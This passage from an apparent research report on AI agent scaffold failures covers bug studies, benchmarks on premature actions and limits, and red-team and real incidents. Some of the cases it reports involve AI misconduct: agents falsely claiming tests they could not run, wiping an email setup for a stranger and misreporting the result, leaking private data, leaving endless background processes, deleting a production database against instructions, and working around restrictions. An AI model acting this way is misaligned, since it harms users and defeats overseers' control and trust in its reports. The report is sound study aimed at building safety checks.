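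Three smaller groups of symptoms are closest to the rules a safety test would check. In 20 bugs, steps ran in the wrong order, stopped early or didn't run at all. In 14, the framework silently ignored a user's setting, and in 12 it kept an incomplete or incorrect log. Together these are 46 bugs, or 11%. In AutoGen, one of the frameworks, code that didn't wait for a save to finish could write data out of order. Another AutoGen bug left the list of available tools out of the log, so the log didn't show which options the model had. The 11% is only a rough guide to how many bugs matter for safety, because a crash can also leave a charge without a log entry, and an ignored setting may affect only which processor is used.

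The bugs that Chen and colleagues collected, which appear only after certain model replies, were harder to notice. The largest group, 108 of the 255 (42%), produced a wrong result with no error or warning. In one case, Codex automatically shortened a long conversation and dropped the record of files it had already edited. The agent then wrote a new plan as if it had just started. In another, the agent claimed to have tested a web page with developer tools that it had no permission to use. The scaffold's log contained no calls to those tools, so a checker could have detected the false claim by comparing it with the log.

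The scaffold also affects what happens after the model gives a bad reply. When a model called a real tool with an argument the scaffold handled badly, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases. Gemini-CLI, which often returns the error to the model and lets it try again, got stuck in a retry loop in 13 of 29 cases. With a payment tool, a retry loop could be worse than a crash.

Bug reports contain much less about outside faults. Zhang and colleagues sorted the triggers of 273 of the bugs they studied into settings, inputs and operations, with no separate category for lost replies or crashes. One exception is a Codex bug in Chen and colleagues' study. After a command timed out, Codex killed the command's main process but waited indefinitely for a child process that had survived. Most of the evidence on scaffold bugs under faults therefore comes from experiments, such as those by Xu and Joshi. Developers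 may seldom report a duplicate charge that happens only when a reply is lost at a particular moment, because they can't easily reproduce it.

Some studies also define "bug" more broadly than others. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026), which describes a system for reproducing scaffold bugs, counts feature requests and missing support for popular models as bugs, though neither would be a defect in a safety test. By contrast, the 122 bugs that Xiong and colleagues found with generated tests are all errors in existing code.

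### Acting before the evidence is in

An agent can take the right action without enough evidence for it. Suppose a customer asks for a refund, saying a charge was duplicated, and the agent pays without checking. The customer may well be right, and then the bank's records will show no error.

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, built a benchmark called SafeActBench to detect such actions. It has 656 cases in six fields, including customer service, finance and healthcare. For each action a, a case lists the facts R(a) that the agent has to establish first:

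a is supported ⇔ the agent has established every r in R(a) before a.

A program checks this condition against the task description, the tool calls and their results, without a language model as judge. Evidence about one charge doesn't count for another, even if the amounts match.

The researchers tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two scaffolds. When an agent only had to say whether a proposed action should go ahead, it was right in 77.9% to 97.7% of cases, depending on the model and scaffold. When it had to gather the evidence and take one action itself, it succeeded in 31.3% to 61.1%. In 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs in which it tried to act, it did so before the evidence was complete. When it waited for complete evidence, it succeeded in at least 93.2% of runs for nine of the ten model-scaffold combinations and 83.3% for the other.

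Lin and colleagues also retested three of the combinations on 43 of the single-action cases, with one decisive record made unavailable in each. The agents still acted in about half of the runs (46.5% to 53.5%), and they had called the affected tool in 65 of the 66 runs in which they acted. A warning that missing evidence doesn't make an action safe had no clear effect. Oddly, when the requester assured the agents that the missing record had passed a check, they acted much less often, in 6 to 10 of the 43 cases. Perhaps the assurance drew attention to the gap, but the experiment can't confirm that.

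These figures don't measure harm, because an unsupported action can still be the right one. They also come from cases written to make the evidence matter. But they suggest that a scaffold could enforce the condition above, which is a safety invariant because nothing that happens later can support an action taken too early. A shop that always requires the same three facts before a refund could attach that requirement to its refund tool. An assistant that handles whatever its user asks for has no fixed list, so someone would have to write R(a) for each task.

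The invariant wouldn't catch an agent that stops investigating too soon. In the 175 cases where the right outcome was to investigate and then do nothing, agents stopped before completing the investigation in 21.7% to 62.9% of runs, so they had not established why doing nothing was correct.

### Runs that end at a limit

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ToolBottleneckBench*, recorded how each failed run ended. They tested 21 configurations of models and settings on invented office tasks that involved accounts, emails, files and calendars. Of the 20,408 runs that a program graded exactly, 3,725 failed:

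| How the failed run ended | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It exceeded the token budget or the call limit | 1,863 | 50.0% |
| A reply reached the length limit | 1,068 | 28.7% |
| The scaffold stopped it because it could no longer succeed within the call limit | 477 | 12.8% |
| The agent reached a wrong conclusion | 204 | 5.5% |
| It broke another rule | 113 | 3.0% |

The first three rows add up to 91.5%, but this total can include failures that the model caused. The scaffold's limits worked as the researchers designed them to, and they were tight. An agent could make only two calls more than the task required, so one that wasted three calls on useless lookups failed at a limit. In that case, the scaffold ended the run because of the model's mistake. The grader also checked for a limit before it checked for a wrong conclusion, so a run with both counts only under the limit.

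Tasks that needed at least 30 sequential calls were almost certain to fail by hitting a limit. They accounted for 896 failures, nearly all from exceeding the token budget. Even excluding these, about 89% of the remaining failures came from hitting a limit.

In other runs, the length limit was clearly the problem. Xu and colleagues increased the number of tools shown to the model from 8 to 128. In six configurations that often ran into the length limit, the success rate fell by 43.7 percentage points. With a limit 16 times as high, it fell by only 2.7 points. The grader had labeled 849 failures as wrong choices of tool, but the agent had made no tool call in any of them, and in 838 the length limit had cut off the reply.

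A run that fails by stopping at its budget still satisfies a budget invariant, so the failure isn't a safety violation in itself. But the budget can run out between two related effects, such as booking a flight and booking the hotel. A tester can therefore inject budget exhaustion as a fault, along with crashes and lost replies.

### Agents with few restrictions

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes an experiment in February 2026 in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that ran around the clock. The agents used OpenClaw and had email accounts, a chat service and unrestricted command-line access. They could also rewrite their own instructions. OpenClaw's security advice is not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent, but this experiment deliberately gave them that access.

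In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent told it a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting the whole email account, asked the researcher twice for confirmation, and wiped its local email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message on the provider's website. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number when someone asked for it directly, then disclosed it when the same person asked for the full email containing it. In a third case, a technical error lost an email that an outsider had sent to an agent. The outsider later said time was running out, and the agent handed over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person.

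Some failures occurred without an attacker. The researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept answering messages it had already answered. An agent asked to monitor a file started two background programs that would never stop, then reported that the setup was complete. But in a similar test, the agent checked for changes for about three minutes and then stopped on its own.

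Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist, and one example is enough for that. They didn't try to estimate how common the failures are. Their set-up was also unusually permissive, so the cases are better evidence about agents without restrictions than about a carefully configured product.

Similar failures have occurred outside such experiments. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor building an app with Replit's coding agent, reported that it had deleted his production database after he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and said the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites during tests and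 internal work. Some of the websites were run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### Faults, invariants and four groups of failure

The table below sorts examples of these failures, and a few from the experiments on interrupted and parallel tool calls, by whether an outside fault triggered the failure and whether an invariant written beforehand would have detected it. The classification is this report's own.

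| Group | Example | Outside fault? | Would an invariant detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold bug under a fault | The scaffold repeats a charge after a lost reply | Yes | Yes: at most one charge per renewal |
| | Codex waits forever after a command times out | Yes | Only with a deadline |
| Scaffold bug without a fault | Parallel tool calls take effect in the wrong order | No | Yes, if a rule fixes the order |
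| | Text in a commit message runs as a command | No | Yes, if the checker compares what ran with what a person approved |
| | Codex forgets its finished edits | No | No, unless it then repeats an effect |
| Permitted but wrong decision | The agent refunds a charge before checking it | No | Only with a list of the required evidence |
| | The agent saves the text of a message as a street name | No | No |
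| Missing permission check | The agent wipes its email setup for a stranger | No | Yes, if only the owner's approval counts |
| | The agent gives an outsider a list of emails | No | Yes, if a rule limits who may receive them |

Testers need fault injection only for the first group. A scripted model can expose the other scaffold bugs and the missing permission checks while every service works, as long as it makes the right requests. Testers who inject a fault into every run would waste much of their effort.

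The email reset also shows that the wording of a rule matters. The agent asked for approval and got it twice, so the authority invariant would have detected the violation only if the checker recorded who gave the approval and accepted it only from the owner.

"Yes" in the last column means that a checker would notice the failure, perhaps only after the damage. "If" means that somebody would first have to write a rule for the checker. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran without any of these rules.

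### Why the shares are not failure rates

These studies don't provide enough information to calculate a failure rate for any group, because bug reports record only the failures, not the number of runs in which a failure could have happened. If 26% of reports concern outside tools, agents might be failing in one run in ten or one in a million.

For Codex and Gemini-CLI, Chen and colleagues kept only reports with a linked code change or comments from at least three people other than the report's author. The sample also can't include silent errors that no user noticed.

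Each category's share of the bugs also depends on the size of the other categories. If better models eliminated the 67 bugs in Chen and colleagues' study that arose when a model did not follow an instruction, the 62 bugs involving badly handled arguments would rise from 24% of the total to 33%, even with no change in the scaffolds.

A run can succeed and still receive a failure label. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST failure categories to the runs of agents that investigate problems. Gemini 3 Flash verified a result incorrectly in 66% of its failed runs, but also in 14% of its successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Judges can also disagree about which label applies. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, gave three additional language models the final answer and the correct answer and had them explain the failures. They sometimes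 gave different causes, even with the same inputs and definitions.

Most of this evidence is also old for this field. Li and colleagues' main GitHub search and Zhang and colleagues' collection both ended in August 2025. The kinds of failure seem more stable than their frequencies. Li and colleagues froze their taxonomy and then applied it to 69 failures from papers published between July 2025 and September 2026, and all but one fitted an existing type.

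### Wrong decisions or missing checks

Most of the harm arguably comes from the model's decisions. One agent wiped its email setup with no network fault to cause it, and in SafeActBench agents acted too early even though the tools worked. Of the 67 ignored instructions in Chen and colleagues' study, developers blamed the model for 22 and merged a change to the scaffold for only 11. In one of the 67 cases, Codex overwrote a user's edits without asking. The user suggested that the scaffold check the file's version first, but an OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". If the model is the main cause, most of the danger could remain even after a tester perfected the scaffold.

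The same cases can support the opposite conclusion. Each harmful decision passed through a program that could have blocked it. Replit responded to the database deletion by separating databases, and Anthropic to its incidents by cutting off internet access. Both measures work whatever the model decides. Users seem to agree, since in 66% of Chen and colleagues' cases they wrote a change to the scaffold themselves or complained about it.

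Two experiments partly support this view, though neither directly tested a safety check. In SafeActBench, GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of single-action runs with one scaffold and in 29% with another. The overall failure rate hardly changed, because the agent failed to act at all in 37% of runs with the second scaffold, up from 1% with the first. A developer worried about wrongful refunds would still consider the drop in early actions a large improvement. In ToolBottleneckBench, Xu and colleagues used ordinary code instead of the model to follow long chains of records, and success rose by 96.6 percentage points. But each record pointed to the next, so the task required no judgement.

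The two views are partly about different things, since a model can cause a failure that a scaffold should have contained. They conflict over whether anyone could have written the necessary rule in advance without disrupting ordinary work too much. Someone clearly could have required an agent to ask its owner before deleting a database or sending private emails to a stranger, and few people would mind that rule. Whether a rule could work for refunds depends on how fixed the shop's policy is. It's hard to imagine any rule that would prevent a message from being saved as a street name, and only a better model would help.

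None of these studies repeated its failures with the missing checks in place. That would be fairly easy for *Agents of Chaos* because Shapira and colleagues published logs of the conversations. A tester could script the agents' requests from those logs and run them through a scaffold that accepts approval only from the owner. The test would show which of the harmful actions the scaffold blocked, but not what the agents would have tried after being blocked.
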